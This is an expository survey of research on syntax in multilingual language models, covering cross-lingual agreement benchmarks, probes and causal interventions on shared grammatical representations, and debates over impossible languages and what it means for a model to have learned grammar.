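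## Syntax in multilingual models

Many language models learn from text in dozens of languages. Such a model may predict the right verb form both in *The keys to the cabinet rust* and in its Spanish translation, *Las llaves del armario se oxidan*. This shows that it handles agreement in both languages, but it could use a separate mechanism for each. A stronger claim is that the model encodes the grammar of both languages in the same subspace, a small set of directions in its vector space. A probe trained on English would then also work on Spanish. The strongest claim, which takes an intervention to test, is that the same parts of the network, such as a particular attention head, compute agreement in both languages.

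### Agreement outside English

In Graichen and colleagues' review of research on syntax in language models, 69% of the papers tested only English, where agreement is unusually simple.

A Basque verb agrees with its subject, object and indirect object, and case endings on the nouns mark these roles. The subject of *sleep* takes the same ending as the object of *see*, as if English had *she sleeps* but used *her sees they* for "she sees them". The ending *-ak* marks both the singular subject of a verb like *see* and its plural object. *Pertsonak zuhaitzak ikusten ditu* normally means "the person sees the trees", but it can also mean "the tree sees the people".

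Ravfogel, Tyers and Goldberg (2018), in *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?*, trained an LSTM on Basque Wikipedia sentences with a verb hidden. The network had to predict whether each of the verb's three possible arguments was singular, plural or absent. Its accuracy was 87.1% for subjects of verbs like *see*, and 93.8% for the role that covers objects and the subjects of verbs like *sleep*. Similar networks trained on English had exceeded 99%. Accuracy for indirect objects was 98.0%, but only about 3.5% of the sentences contained one, and the network found just 54.9% of them.

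In sentences with a single verb and no *-ak*, the first two scores rose to 92.6% and 97.2%, so ambiguous endings and competing verbs explain part of the difficulty. The comparison with English is also somewhat unfair, because the Basque network had to choose among three options instead of two, and because Basque speakers often omit the subject, which can leave the sentence without the answer.

That network learned agreement from labelled examples. Mueller, Nicolai and colleagues (2020) tested language models instead. In *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Evaluation of Word Prediction Models*, they translated Marvin and Linzen's English agreement templates into French, German, Hebrew and Russian to create a test set called CLAMS. They trained one LSTM per language on about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia, and another LSTM with the same settings on all five languages together. The table gives accuracy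 in percent, with chance at 50%. The last two columns show the monolingual models' accuracy on main verbs that follow a subject relative clause (*The officers that love the skater smile*) or an object relative clause (*The farmer that the parents love swims*).

| Language | Monolingual, average | Multilingual, average | After a subject relative | After an object relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77 | 74 | 60 | 55 |
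| French | 83 | 78 | 71 | 52 |
| German | 90 | 81 | 94 | 81 |
| Hebrew | 88 | 81 | 91 | 56 |
| Russian | 85 | 76 | 88 | 60 |

Mueller and colleagues had expected the multilingual model to benefit from seeing similar constructions in several languages, but its average was lower than the monolingual models' in every language. This result doesn't rule out a benefit, because the multilingual LSTM had to fit five vocabularies and five grammars into the same number of units, which could have hidden any improvement.

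Accuracy was generally higher in languages with richer word endings, which give more clues to sentence structure. German word order may have helped too. In *Der Autor, der die Architekten liebt, lacht* ("The author who loves the architects laughs"), the verb *liebt* comes right before the main verb and has the same number, so a model could copy that number. Copying fails after object relatives, where the German score was 13 points lower.

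Multilingual BERT did well on the English part of CLAMS, had mixed results in French and German, and did poorly in Hebrew and Russian. In *Evaluating German Transformer Language Models with Syntactic Agreement Tests*, Zaczynska, Feldhus and colleagues (2020) found that a BERT trained only on German could handle constructions that English lacks. It scored 96% on subjects like *die die Pflanze liebenden Autoren* (literally "the the plant loving authors") and 80% on sentences that begin with the object, but only 62% on the second verb in sentences like *Der Autor redet mit Menschen und lacht* ("The author talks with people and laughs"). The low score may partly reflect the method, because the researchers scored whole sentences without masking the verb, which gave BERT access to the word it was predicting.

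### Pairs for 101 languages

CLAMS needed fluent speakers to write a grammar for each language. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* describes a program that builds minimal pairs in four steps from UD treebanks and UniMorph, a database of word forms and their grammatical features.

1. It finds sentences in which a noun is the subject of a finite verb or a participle.
2. It checks whether the language really requires agreement in that situation.
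3. It replaces the verb with a form that has a different number, person or gender, as in *The boy walks* and *The boy walk*.
4. It keeps at most 100 pairs for each type of agreement, and favours rare combinations of properties so that easy sentences do not dominate.

The second step is necessary because a different verb form is not always an error. In Turkish, *Oğlanlar yürüyorlar* and *Oğlanlar yürüyor* both mean that the boys are walking, although only the first has a plural verb. The program therefore uses the treebanks to estimate

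P(verb is plural | subject is plural, subject comes before verb),

and does the same for other features and for the opposite word order. This probability is 0.989 in Dutch and 0.161 in Turkish. The program discards a type of agreement if its probability is significantly below 0.9, so it makes no pairs from Turkish plural subjects. If there is too little data to decide, it keeps the pairs and marks them as uncertain.

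The result is 128,321 pairs in 101 languages, with a strong bias towards Indo-European ones. The researchers tested 42 models from 2024 and 2025. The best two, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 27 billion, both averaged 90.2% accuracy. Llama scored 97.8% on the 10% of languages most common on the web, but 81.1% on the least common 60%.

Small monolingual models again did surprisingly well. The Goldfish models, each trained on at most one gigabyte of text in a single language, averaged 93.8% over the 70 languages that have one, against 92.6% for the large Llama model and 93.2% for Gemma. A lack of units is less likely to explain the multilingual models' lower scores here than in CLAMS, because these models are far larger. They may have been trained on too little text in rare languages, or that text may be of poor quality. The researchers could not separate these causes from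 the effect of sharing one set of vectors among many languages.

They also looked for properties that predict the size of a model's preference, log P(good sentence) − log P(bad sentence). Attractors reduced it, while intervening nouns that matched the subject increased it. It was also smaller when the good sentence as a whole was improbable, and when the tokenizer split the correct verb into more pieces than the wrong one. Each extra piece adds a probability to multiply, which can lower the correct verb's score for reasons unrelated to grammar. Person agreement was the easiest, perhaps because first- and second-person subjects are nearly always one of a few pronouns. The distance between subject and verb did not reduce the preference once the other properties were taken into account.

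Chat versions of the models scored about 3 points lower than the base versions, though log-probability can mislead for instruction-tuned models.

Graichen and colleagues found a similar effect of resources in 1,557 accuracy scores from 76 studies of 113 languages. They used a five-level classification of languages by digital support, meaning the available data and software. Each higher level was associated with about 7 more points of accuracy, after controlling for the type of model and the area of grammar. This evidence is only partly independent of MultiBLiMP, which supplied 77% of the agreement scores.

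### What automatic construction misses

MultiBLiMP covers only agreement, because its program creates errors by changing the form of a verb. The program can also mishandle rules that depend on something other than word order. A French participle agrees with its subject after the auxiliary *être* (*elles sont montées*) but not after *avoir* (*elles ont monté*), and the estimated probability mixes the two cases. Because the dataset covers 101 languages, the researchers could check only samples of the pairs by hand.

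For *BLiMP-RO*, Popa, Feroiu and colleagues (2026) wrote roughly ten Romanian sentence pairs for each of 50 phenomena. Many of these phenomena have no counterpart in MultiBLiMP. Romanian requires a double negative in *Nimeni nu a venit* ("Nobody came", literally "nobody not has come"), marks some objects with the word *pe*, and often repeats an object as a short pronoun. At least 50 native speakers judged each pair, and they chose the intended sentence 96% of the time. The researchers also generated another 5,942 pairs with the help of a language model and had annotators check them.

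The table gives accuracy in percent for two models trained on Romanian and two multilingual ones. RoGPT2 has 124 million parameters, while the multilingual models have 7 and 9 billion.

| Model | Training languages | MultiBLiMP, Romanian pairs | BLiMP-RO, linguists' pairs | BLiMP-RO, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoGPT2 | Romanian | 95 | 90 | 94 |
| RoBERT | Romanian | 98 | 92 | 95 |
| EuroLLM-9B | many | 96 | 82 | 91 |
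| Salamandra-7B | many | 94 | 82 | 90 |

The multilingual models score about as well as the Romanian ones on MultiBLiMP but 8 to 10 points lower on the linguists' pairs, so most of the difference would not have shown up in agreement scores alone. The gap is only 3 to 5 points on the larger, model-written set, perhaps because language models tend to write more typical sentences than linguists looking for a clear contrast.

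Hand-built sets can also record degrees of acceptability. Popa and colleagues note that the Dutch set BLiMP-NL and the Turkish set TurBLiMP include graded ratings of sentences as well as a label for the correct sentence in each pair. Graded ratings suit cases like the Turkish plural, where one verb form is more usual but neither is wrong. MultiBLiMP has to leave such cases out.

### One subspace for several languages

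These scores don't show whether a model represents different languages in the same way. In *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020) trained structural probes on multilingual BERT and tested them on languages absent from the probes' training data. They used UD trees for Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English, Farsi, Finnish, French, German, Indonesian, Latvian and Spanish.

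They used two baselines: one links each word to the next, and the other is multilingual BERT with random weights in its attention layers but its trained vectors for word pieces and positions. The table gives UUAS for seven of the languages and the average for all eleven. The last column gives the share of the probe's gain over the better baseline that remains when the probe is trained only on the other ten languages.

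| Test language | Better baseline | Probe trained on this language | Probe trained on the other ten | Gain kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latvian | 53.0 | 77.1 | 73.7 | 86 |
| Arabic | 57.1 | 72.8 | 70.4 | 85 |
| Spanish | 55.3 | 79.4 | 75.5 | 84 |
| Finnish | 54.9 | 76.3 | 70.7 | 74 |
| Farsi | 52.6 | 70.7 | 63.3 | 59 |
| English | 57.4 | 80.1 | 68.9 | 51 |
| Chinese | 44.2 | 66.3 | 51.3 | 32 |
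| Average of all eleven | 54.8 | 76.8 | 70.4 | 71 |

On average, a probe that was not trained on a language still recovers most of what a probe trained on that language does. A single probe trained on all eleven languages kept 88% of the gain. The low figure for Chinese shows that the overlap is far from complete.

Chi and colleagues also measured the angles between the subspaces the probes learned for different languages. Smaller angles were associated with better transfer, with a rank correlation of 0.78.

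Word order had little effect on how well probes linked adjectives to their nouns. Some of the languages nearly always put adjectives before the noun and others nearly always after it, while French does both. Probes trained on either group of languages found French adjectives about equally well in both positions. This is a fairly easy test, because an adjective usually stands next to its noun in either order.

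The difference between the vectors of two linked words also depended on the type of link. Chi and colleagues computed B(h_head − h_dependent) for each link, where B is the probe's matrix, and plotted the results in two dimensions. Links of the same type tended to cluster together, with English and French examples mixed, although the probe was trained without type labels. In the model with random weights, clusters formed around individual words, such as *for* and its French equivalent *pour*.

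The clusters did not match UD exactly. Definite articles, possessives and demonstratives formed separate clusters, although all three are determiners in UD. Adjectives before the noun also clustered separately from adjectives after it, so the subspace contains some information about word order as well as grammatical relations. This evidence is visual and depends on t-SNE, a plotting method that places similar vectors near each other. A simpler linear projection showed no clear pattern. The polar probe's numerical scores are stronger evidence that directions encode link types, but its training data included the labels.

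Chi and colleagues could not fully separate shared grammar from shared word pieces, though they found some transfer between languages with very few word pieces in common. The amount of sharing also varies between models, as the transfer of English grammaticality probes showed.

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, used sparse autoencoders to find features for number, gender and tense in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B that were common to many languages. Removing only these multilingual features brought classifiers close to chance in all the languages, so most of the information the classifiers relied on was shared. Changing the features also altered the models' translations in the intended way, which shows that the models use them.

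### The same parts in English and Spanish

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, traced how Gemma 2B computes subject-verb agreement. They copied the outputs of single components between sentence openings with a singular subject and openings with a plural one. The same attention head, in layer 13, had the largest effect in both English and Spanish.

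The output of this head lies mostly along one direction, with singular subjects at one end and plural subjects at the other. Neurons in the same and later layers respond to this direction. The most important of these neurons raises the scores of plural verbs like *are* when its activation is positive and of singular verbs like *is* when it is negative. It has the same effect on the Spanish verbs.

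Ferrando and Costa-jussà then found the direction from English sentences alone and used it to change the head's output in Spanish ones:

new output = old output ± α × English number direction,

where α sets the strength. Adding the direction made Gemma 2B prefer a plural Spanish verb after a singular subject, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The most likely words other than verbs stayed mostly the same. In a newer model, Gemma 2 2B, the preference also moved in the right direction but reversed completely only with plural subjects.

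Gemma's last layer contributed much more in Spanish than in English, and it had neurons specific to languages other than English. Gemma therefore uses the same signal for grammatical number in both languages, but the later step of choosing a word is partly separate. Because English and Spanish are related, use the same alphabet and were tested with similar sentences, the experiment can't show which of these similarities the shared signal depends on.

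### Language type, vocabulary and prompt format

Two studies from August 2026 included many more languages. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, tested every attention head of six models in 29 languages. They copied a head's output from a prompt with the right subject into a prompt with a different one, and calculated

recovery = (D after copying − D before) / (D with the right subject − D before),

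where D is the model's score for the right verb form minus its score for the other one. This gives each language a map of the heads that matter, and a correlation between two maps from the same model shows how similar they are. Among languages whose verbs change with the subject, the correlation averaged 0.59, and it was positive for every contrast they tested. High values were not limited to closely related languages.

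By a second measure, which also works where the verb does not change, the 24 inflecting languages were more similar to one another than to Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish. In all six models, English resembled the inflecting languages more in the third person singular (*he speaks*) than in the other persons. Gidi and colleagues conclude that sharing depends on whether languages have to carry out the same grammatical operation. Ancestry seems to matter less, since the three Scandinavian languages are related to German, which inflects.

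A simpler possible explanation for the other languages' low similarity is noise. When *I speak* becomes *you speak*, the verb stays the same, so copying a head can have only a small effect on it. Small effects produce noisy maps, which correlate weakly even if the same heads are involved. The non-inflecting languages also had fairly low similarity to one another, as this explanation predicts.

The prompt format is also a concern, because all the prompts were translations of "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he", with the pronoun right before the missing verb. A model might complete such a line using heads that continue grammar tables, and these heads could be the same in every language but have little to do with agreement in ordinary sentences. The English result shows that format is not the whole explanation, because the format was the same for all persons. But the prompts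 contained no attractors or noun subjects, and Gidi and colleagues acknowledge that the heads may not generalize to natural text.

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) tested four models with about 1 to 3 billion parameters on full sentences in fifteen languages. They studied number agreement (*The man near the cabinet is*), the gender of pronouns (*Mary lied because she*) and embedded questions (*I know what she saw*). Not every construction could be tested in every language. Chinese, for example, has no number agreement.

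For each language and construction, they trained a single direction a, of length 1, so that changing a vector along it would change the model's prediction. If b is the vector in the current sentence and s the vector in a sentence with the opposite value, the new vector is

b′ = b + (s · a − b · a) × a.

For example, if a is (1, 0), b is (2, 1) and s is (−3, 5), then b′ is (−3, 1), with its first number from s and its second from b. Boguraev and colleagues then applied directions from one language to sentences in another. In all four models and all three constructions, this changed predictions significantly more than two controls did. One control paired the sentences with unrelated words as answers, and the other used directions from a different construction.

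Transfer was weaker between languages whose syntax differed more, as measured by a database of grammatical properties. Language family predicted transfer less well. Related languages had a clear advantage at only some positions in the sentence, and none for embedded questions. Transfer was strongest both to and from the languages most similar to the rest of the sample. The amount of training text usually mattered less, but this comparison covered one model and only 7 to 13 languages.

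Languages with similar syntax tend to share more word pieces and related words, and fifteen languages were too few to measure the effects of syntax and vocabulary separately. Shared vocabulary can't explain all of the transfer, because transfer between languages with different scripts was also better than the controls. Agreement directions trained on *is* and *are* also worked on *has* and *have*. In the corresponding test for embedded questions, transfer was not significantly better than with random answers at most positions.

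That test changed the verbs but not the subjects. The sentences in different languages were close translations, so a direction could partly encode the contrast between *man* and *men*, and between their translations, instead of number in general. As Boguraev and colleagues argue, the better transfer between similar languages is some evidence against this, but it may also occur because models align the words of similar languages more closely.

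Conjugation prompts and full sentences have little in common, so the sharing across languages does not depend on one format. But both studies used matching templates in every language. A stricter test would be to learn a direction from one kind of sentence in one language, then apply it to a different kind of sentence, with unrelated nouns, in another language.

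## What it would mean for a model to have learned grammar

The case that language models have learned grammar rests on four premises.

1. Some contrasts between good and bad sentences depend on rules about hierarchical structure, as English agreement does.
2. Models get these contrasts right in new sentences, as their scores on agreement tests and BLiMP suggest.
3. Probes can read syntactic trees from the models' vectors.
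4. The models use the structure that the probes read, which only interventions can test.

The first premise is true of a language as a whole but may not be true of a particular test, as Vázquez Martínez and colleagues showed with their simple rules for BLiMP. The second premise is better supported for some constructions than for others. In the accuracy scores that Graichen and colleagues collected from outside benchmarks, agreement was above average, while negation, argument structure and a mixed category called hierarchical structure were below average.

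The last two premises must also concern the same structure. Probes recover whole trees, but the best causal evidence concerns only whether the subject is singular or plural. The causal experiment that most closely matches the probing results is Tucker and colleagues' experiment with whole trees in BERT.

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion needs a fifth, about what counts as grammar.

### Four senses of having learned grammar

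*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks whether language models could be models of performance (how people use language), of competence (the knowledge behind that use) or of acquisition (how people learn it). The claim that a model has learned grammar can have four senses along these lines:

- **Behaviour:** the model tells good sentences from bad ones, including new ones.
- **Preference:** when its training data fit both a rule about structure and a rule about word order, the model adopts the rule about structure.
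- **Competence:** the model has a system of rules that is distinct from its use of them, so that some errors come from limits on applying the rules.
- **Acquisition:** the way the model learns explains how children learn.

Two imaginary systems show how different these senses are. The first is a table that lists a probability for every possible string of up to 20 words, filled in by someone who knows English. The second is a model whose vectors contain a perfect tree for every sentence, but which predicts verbs that agree with the most recent noun instead of using the trees.

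| Sense | Table of word sequences | Perfect but idle trees |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | yes, up to 20 words | no, it prefers *The keys to the cabinet rusts* |
| Preference | no, it does not generalize from data | no, its predictions follow word order |
| Competence | no, it contains only the results of the rules | debatable |
| Acquisition | no | no |

Whether the second system has learned grammar is debatable, and depends on why it doesn't use its trees to make predictions. A person who says *The keys to the cabinet rusts* when distracted can usually correct it on reflection. No amount of time or memory would make the second system use its trees, so it does not have competence in that sense. But if a little further training connected the trees to its predictions, we might say that it had the knowledge all along.

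A machine could combine the two by containing trees it never uses and taking its predictions from the table. It would satisfy the first three premises on any test with short sentences. The argument needs the fourth premise because this machine still would not follow grammatical rules.

No real model is such a table, because even a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ strings of 20 words, far too many for a model with billions of parameters to store. A related objection is that language models are only models of the text they learned from. *Modelling Language* (2024) replies that a language model has to generalize from its training text to new text, unlike a compressed image, which is meant to reproduce one original. This reply rules out simple storage, but a model could also generalize by using many rules of thumb.

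### Rules learned from ambiguous data

English questions are the standard test of the second sense. *The key does rust* becomes *Does the key rust?*, which fits two rules. One moves the auxiliary verb of the main clause to the front, and the other moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The rules differ on a sentence like *The keys that don't rust do open the door*. The first correctly gives *Do the keys that don't rust open the door?* The second gives *Don't the keys that rust do open the door?*

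Chomsky assumed that children very rarely hear such revealing questions. If they learn the structural rule anyway, something other than the data must favour it. This is the best-known example of the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, which holds that children know more about their language than their experience could have taught them.

Linzen and Baroni describe a 2020 experiment by McCoy, Frank and Linzen in which neural networks learned to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both a structural rule and a linear one, and the researchers then tested the networks on sentences where the rules give different results. Some types of network favored the structural rule, but changing only the random starting weights could have a large effect on the outcome. Even the types that followed the structural rule for questions followed a linear one in a similar test of agreement.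 Only networks that received the correct parse trees for both the statement and the question reliably favored the structural rule.

An earlier version of the experiment gives a real example of information that probes can read but the network does not use. Probes identified both the main verb's auxiliary and the first auxiliary from the networks' vectors with high accuracy, regardless of which one the network moved.

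Later results are more favourable. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) describes work by Ahuja and colleagues (2025), who trained language models on English-like text in which the subject was always next to its verb. The text could include *I saw the key to the cabinets* but not *The key to the cabinets is on the table*. The models preferred *is* to *are* in the second sentence, although a rule that verbs agree with the most recent noun would have fitted all of their training data.

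Ahuja and colleagues also used the question data from McCoy and colleagues' work. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) report that a more realistic training task led models to the structural rule on the same data. They compare this to Bayesian learning, in which

P(grammar | data) ∝ P(data | grammar) × P(grammar).

If two grammars fit the questions equally well, the learner can still use the rest of the data and the simplicity of each grammar to choose between them. For example, a grammar that builds *the key to the cabinets* the same way before and after the verb needs fewer rules than one with separate rules for each position. The learner can therefore get indirect evidence about a construction it has never encountered.

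These experiments are good evidence that a network can learn a structural rule without built-in trees. Whether it does depends on the training task, so the preference for a structural rule does not come from the network alone. The training text was also simplified, so the experiments do not show whether the speech children hear contains enough indirect evidence to learn such a rule.

### Rules and errors in applying them

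The third sense separates knowing a rule from applying it successfully. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) cites Fox and Katzir's 2024 argument that language models fail to make this distinction and also fail to distinguish what is correct from what is likely. Katzir's likelihood objection concerns the second distinction, and the probes for grammaticality are the main evidence against that objection.

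According to Linzen and Baroni, Lakretz and colleagues (2019) switched off single units in Gulordava and colleagues' LSTM to find which ones it relied on for agreement. Two units stored the subject's number, one for singular and one for plural. Another group followed the sentence's structure and signalled when to store and release that number. A separate set of units used only linear distance.

In *The kid that the parents of our neighbour like is tall*, the structural circuit holds *kid* until it reaches *is*. Only the distance units are left to handle *like*, and the singular *neighbour* biases them toward the wrong form. The network therefore made more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one. The cause was limited storage, not the lack of a structural rule. Linguists explain many human errors in a similar way, but unlike a person, the network cannot go back over the sentence to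 correct itself.

Some linguists reject a sharp line between competence and performance. Linzen and Baroni note that these linguists see grammar as a large collection of tricks. If they are right, people may differ from networks only in having more and better tricks.

Futrell and Mahowald instead borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of real patterns. People believe that the moon is not made of cheese even if they have never thought about it, so there may be nothing in the brain that corresponds to this belief. Attributing the belief to them still helps predict what they will say. Similarly, grammatical rules could be a true description of a brain or a model without matching any one part of it. Futrell and Mahowald add that if learning grammar required a circuit that implements a rule exactly, brains would not count as having learned it either.

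This is a reasonable standard for a complicated system, but prediction alone is not enough, because grammatical rules would also predict everything in the imaginary table. Interventions are still needed to show that the model's own computation follows the pattern.

### Impossible languages

If people are born with a preference for structural rules, some conceivable languages should be impossible for them to learn. In 2023, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull wrote in the *New York Times* that programs like ChatGPT learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". On this view, such programs can't explain why human languages are the way they are.

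In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested the claim by training small GPT-2 models from scratch on altered English text, five for each language. They measured perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the average surprisal per token in bits. The control, which was unaltered or nearly unaltered English, always had the lowest perplexity, but the reversed languages came close and the languages with counting rules came very close.

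In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later tried these languages on larger models. The table shows the percentage by which perplexity exceeded that of the matching control for GPT-2 and two sizes of Qwen2.5. In the controls for the last two rows, the reversal marker has no effect and the number marker comes right after the verb.

| Altered language | *The keys open the old garden door* becomes | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters |
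|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random order for each sentence | *old keys the door The open garden* | 83.9 | 33.6 | 39.3 |
| Arbitrary order, fixed for each sentence length | *garden The open door the keys old* | 58.3 | 21.8 | 17.0 |
| Every other word first | *The open old door keys the garden* | 30.3 | 13.3 | 10.1 |
| Reversed after a marker | *The keys (reverse) door garden old the open* | 9.9 | 5.5 | 2.9 |
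| Number marker four words after the verb | *The keys open the old garden door (plural)* | 32.9 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The first row is weak evidence about the learner, because random shuffling adds uncertainty that no learner could remove. Seven different words have 5,040 possible orders, so shuffling them can add as much as log₂ 5,040, or about 12.3 bits. The other changes are reversible, so each English sentence corresponds to exactly one altered sentence with the same probability. A perfect learner would therefore reach the same perplexity on both, and any gap in those rows comes from the learner.

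Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, accept that models find the second language hard but deny that this is a human-like preference. They argue that using a different arbitrary order for each sentence length amounts to many languages at once, which should be hard for any learner. They give more weight to the impossible languages that models learn almost as easily as English. Futrell and Mahowald reply that every impossible language in Kallini and colleagues' study was harder than English. Both descriptions are accurate, and the dispute is over how much a small difference in difficulty matters.

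Reversing a whole sentence is a poor test of a preference for hierarchy because every pair of words keeps the same linear distance and the same tree distance, and phrases stay together. Unsurprisingly, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (Luo, Ramscar and Love, 2024) reports that models did equally well on forward and backward scientific text. Reversing only part of a sentence is a better test because it breaks up phrases.

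The counting rule is closer to what linguists consider impossible, but its control is also a problem, because putting a marker right after the verb is itself a rule about linear position, with a count of zero instead of four. The comparison may show only that short distances are easier than long ones. In the title of a 2025 reply, Tim Hunter objects that Kallini and colleagues did not compare impossible languages with ones based on phrases. Kallini and colleagues themselves attribute the models' preference to information locality, the tendency for words that help predict each other to be close together.

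In the models that learned the marker rules, Kallini and colleagues also copied vectors from a sentence with a plural subject into one with a singular subject and checked whether the predicted marker changed. In the control and both counting languages, number information moved from the subject to the position just before the marker. The control model reached nearly 100% on this test earlier in training than the counting models. A mechanism that carries number from a subject can therefore serve a counting rule as well as ordinary agreement, so finding one in an English model is not enough to show that the model's rule depends on structure. Probing for phrases also showed little difference between models trained on possible and impossible languages, which weakens the third premise.

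### Replications and larger models

Ziv and colleagues repeated the comparison in nine languages with six kinds of alteration. For each pair of real and altered languages, they averaged the difference in perplexity over training. GPT-2's average perplexity was lower on the real language in 28 of 54 cases, which is close to chance (p = 0.89). It was lower in eight of nine languages when neighbouring words swapped places, but in only two of nine when the whole sentence was reversed, and also in two of nine when the first and third words swapped places.

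That leaves 16 of 27 for the other three alterations. The overall count includes full reversal, which preserves hierarchy, and a swap that leaves most of a long sentence untouched. It also gives tiny differences the same weight as large ones. The total computing time suggests a single training run per language, so some of the tiny differences may be random. Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that their tokenizer and training settings differed from those of Kallini and colleagues, but point out that a human-like preference should not disappear with a reasonable change of settings.

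They also asked whether real languages as a group were easier than altered ones, and found that each real language scored much like its own altered versions. Russian and Italian were harder than the altered versions of every other language. *Anything Goes?* (Yang, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear division between real and impossible languages, although its models showed some human-like preferences. But perplexity per word is a doubtful way to compare languages. Languages like Finnish put more information into each word, which makes words harder to predict without making the language harder to learn.

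Other papers disagree about the basic result. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) again found that models learn impossible languages less well than natural ones. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) argues that Kallini and colleagues' ranking of impossible languages is arbitrary, because no linguistic measure determines how impossible each language is.

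Jia and colleagues conclude that large models master impossible languages as long as the altered text preserves the meaning. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the gap was below 3% on the partly reversed and counting languages, but 10% and 17% on the two reversible shuffles. The Qwen models had already been trained on about 18 trillion tokens before being fine-tuned on the altered text. The experiment therefore tests how well a model already trained on English adapts, not which language an untrained model would learn more easily.

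A small average gap can also hide a larger one on the words that matter. If one token in 20 were a number marker and the whole 1.2% gap came from the markers, the model would typically give the correct marker about 21% less probability than the control model does. Kallini and colleagues therefore measured GPT-2's predictions of the markers directly, and found that they were best in the control language.

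People may be able to learn these languages. Futrell and Mahowald point out that in a 2003 experiment by Musso and colleagues, people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one. Those who believe in an innate limit cite the same experiment because the two versions engaged different regions of the brain. If adults learn possible and impossible languages with similar ease, then ease of learning is a questionable standard for models.

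### What the models mean for linguistic theory

Universal Grammar is the innate knowledge that, in Chomsky's theory, guides children to the right rules. Linzen and Baroni conclude that if a network without a built-in structural constraint of this kind performs a syntactic task as people do, the constraint is not necessary for the task. It doesn't follow that the data alone are enough, because any finite set of sentences fits infinitely many rules. Every learner therefore needs some bias, and a network's design and starting weights provide one.

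Futrell and Mahowald go further and argue that language models should change how linguists think about innate bias. A hard bias excludes linear rules, while a soft bias makes them unlikely, for example by giving them a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, which enough evidence can overcome. Very large networks generalize well even though they are flexible enough to memorize their training data, whereas linguists often assumed that good generalization requires hard limits. If a learner's bias is soft, it should also learn an unnatural rule slowly instead of failing, which fits GPT-2's progress with the counting languages.

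They do not think that models replace linguistic theory. They cite Piantadosi (2023) as the opposite extreme, the view that decades of theory about linguistic structure were a mistake and that neural networks should be the new foundation. This view has some historical support. Systems built from hand-written rules could not handle the exceptions in real language, and in 2011 Berwick and colleagues doubted that recurrent networks could do much better than models that predict each word from the previous one. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, argues that accepting the models' success may mean giving up some old ideas about how to evaluate knowledge of language.

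But a working system is not yet an explanation. Researchers needed concepts from linguistics, such as subject, attractor and island, even to ask what the models had learned. Futrell and Mahowald add that without linguistic theory, researchers would have no clear way to ask why human languages are the way they are.

Philip Resnik, one of 25 commentators on Futrell and Mahowald, doubts that models reveal much about the human mind. If aliens learned to write by reading every text ever produced, he asks, why would we expect their brains to work like ours? Futrell and Mahowald answer that hard problems have few solutions, so different systems that solve the same one are likely to resemble each other. For example, artificial networks trained to recognize objects developed stages similar to those in the primate visual system. Resnik replies that language breaks down into separate smaller problems,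 each of which could have many solutions. The evidence from agreement does not settle this, because people and models both make attraction errors but differ on relative clauses.

Tom McCoy, another commentator, suggests that models may succeed because they have learned the structures proposed by generative linguists (in Chomsky's tradition). Futrell and Mahowald agree that this would be a striking victory for those linguists. They consider the idea untested, but think the models' success already supports theories in which people learn language from patterns of use.

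Lan and colleagues (2024) use the models' failures to defend the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. According to Ziv and colleagues, Lan's team found that models do not match people on phenomena such as islands. If a model fails after reading far more text than any child hears, the text alone may be insufficient, and children must have something the model lacks.

English allows *I know who the family bought the painting by last year* but not *I know who the painting by fetched a high price*. In an older result that Linzen and Baroni describe, one of two similar LSTMs accepted both sentences and the other rejected both. Such a failure may reveal more about a particular network than about what the text contains. Futrell and Mahowald warn against treating the weaknesses of current models as permanent. Critics had tested earlier models on whether *Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts* is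 grammatical if *glart* can be both a kind of alien and a verb meaning "please". Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, gave the intended answer and added that the answer would depend on which noun the verb takes as its subject. But this was a single prompt, and explaining a sentence may use different abilities from producing one.

The fourth sense, an account of how children learn, remains the hardest to meet. Linzen and Baroni cite an estimate that children hear at most 10 million words a year. At that rate, a child would need 800 years to hear the 8 billion words GPT-2 was trained on, and more than a million years to hear Qwen2.5's training text. Children also learn by seeing and doing things with other people. Lidz and Howitt argue in *LLMs are not children* that formal linguistic theory still explains both human languages and the course of children's learning better than the models do.

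Futrell and Mahowald respond that researchers can train small models on child-sized amounts of text and control what that text contains. They accept that some structures might prove impossible to learn from that much data, but write that this would be informative too.
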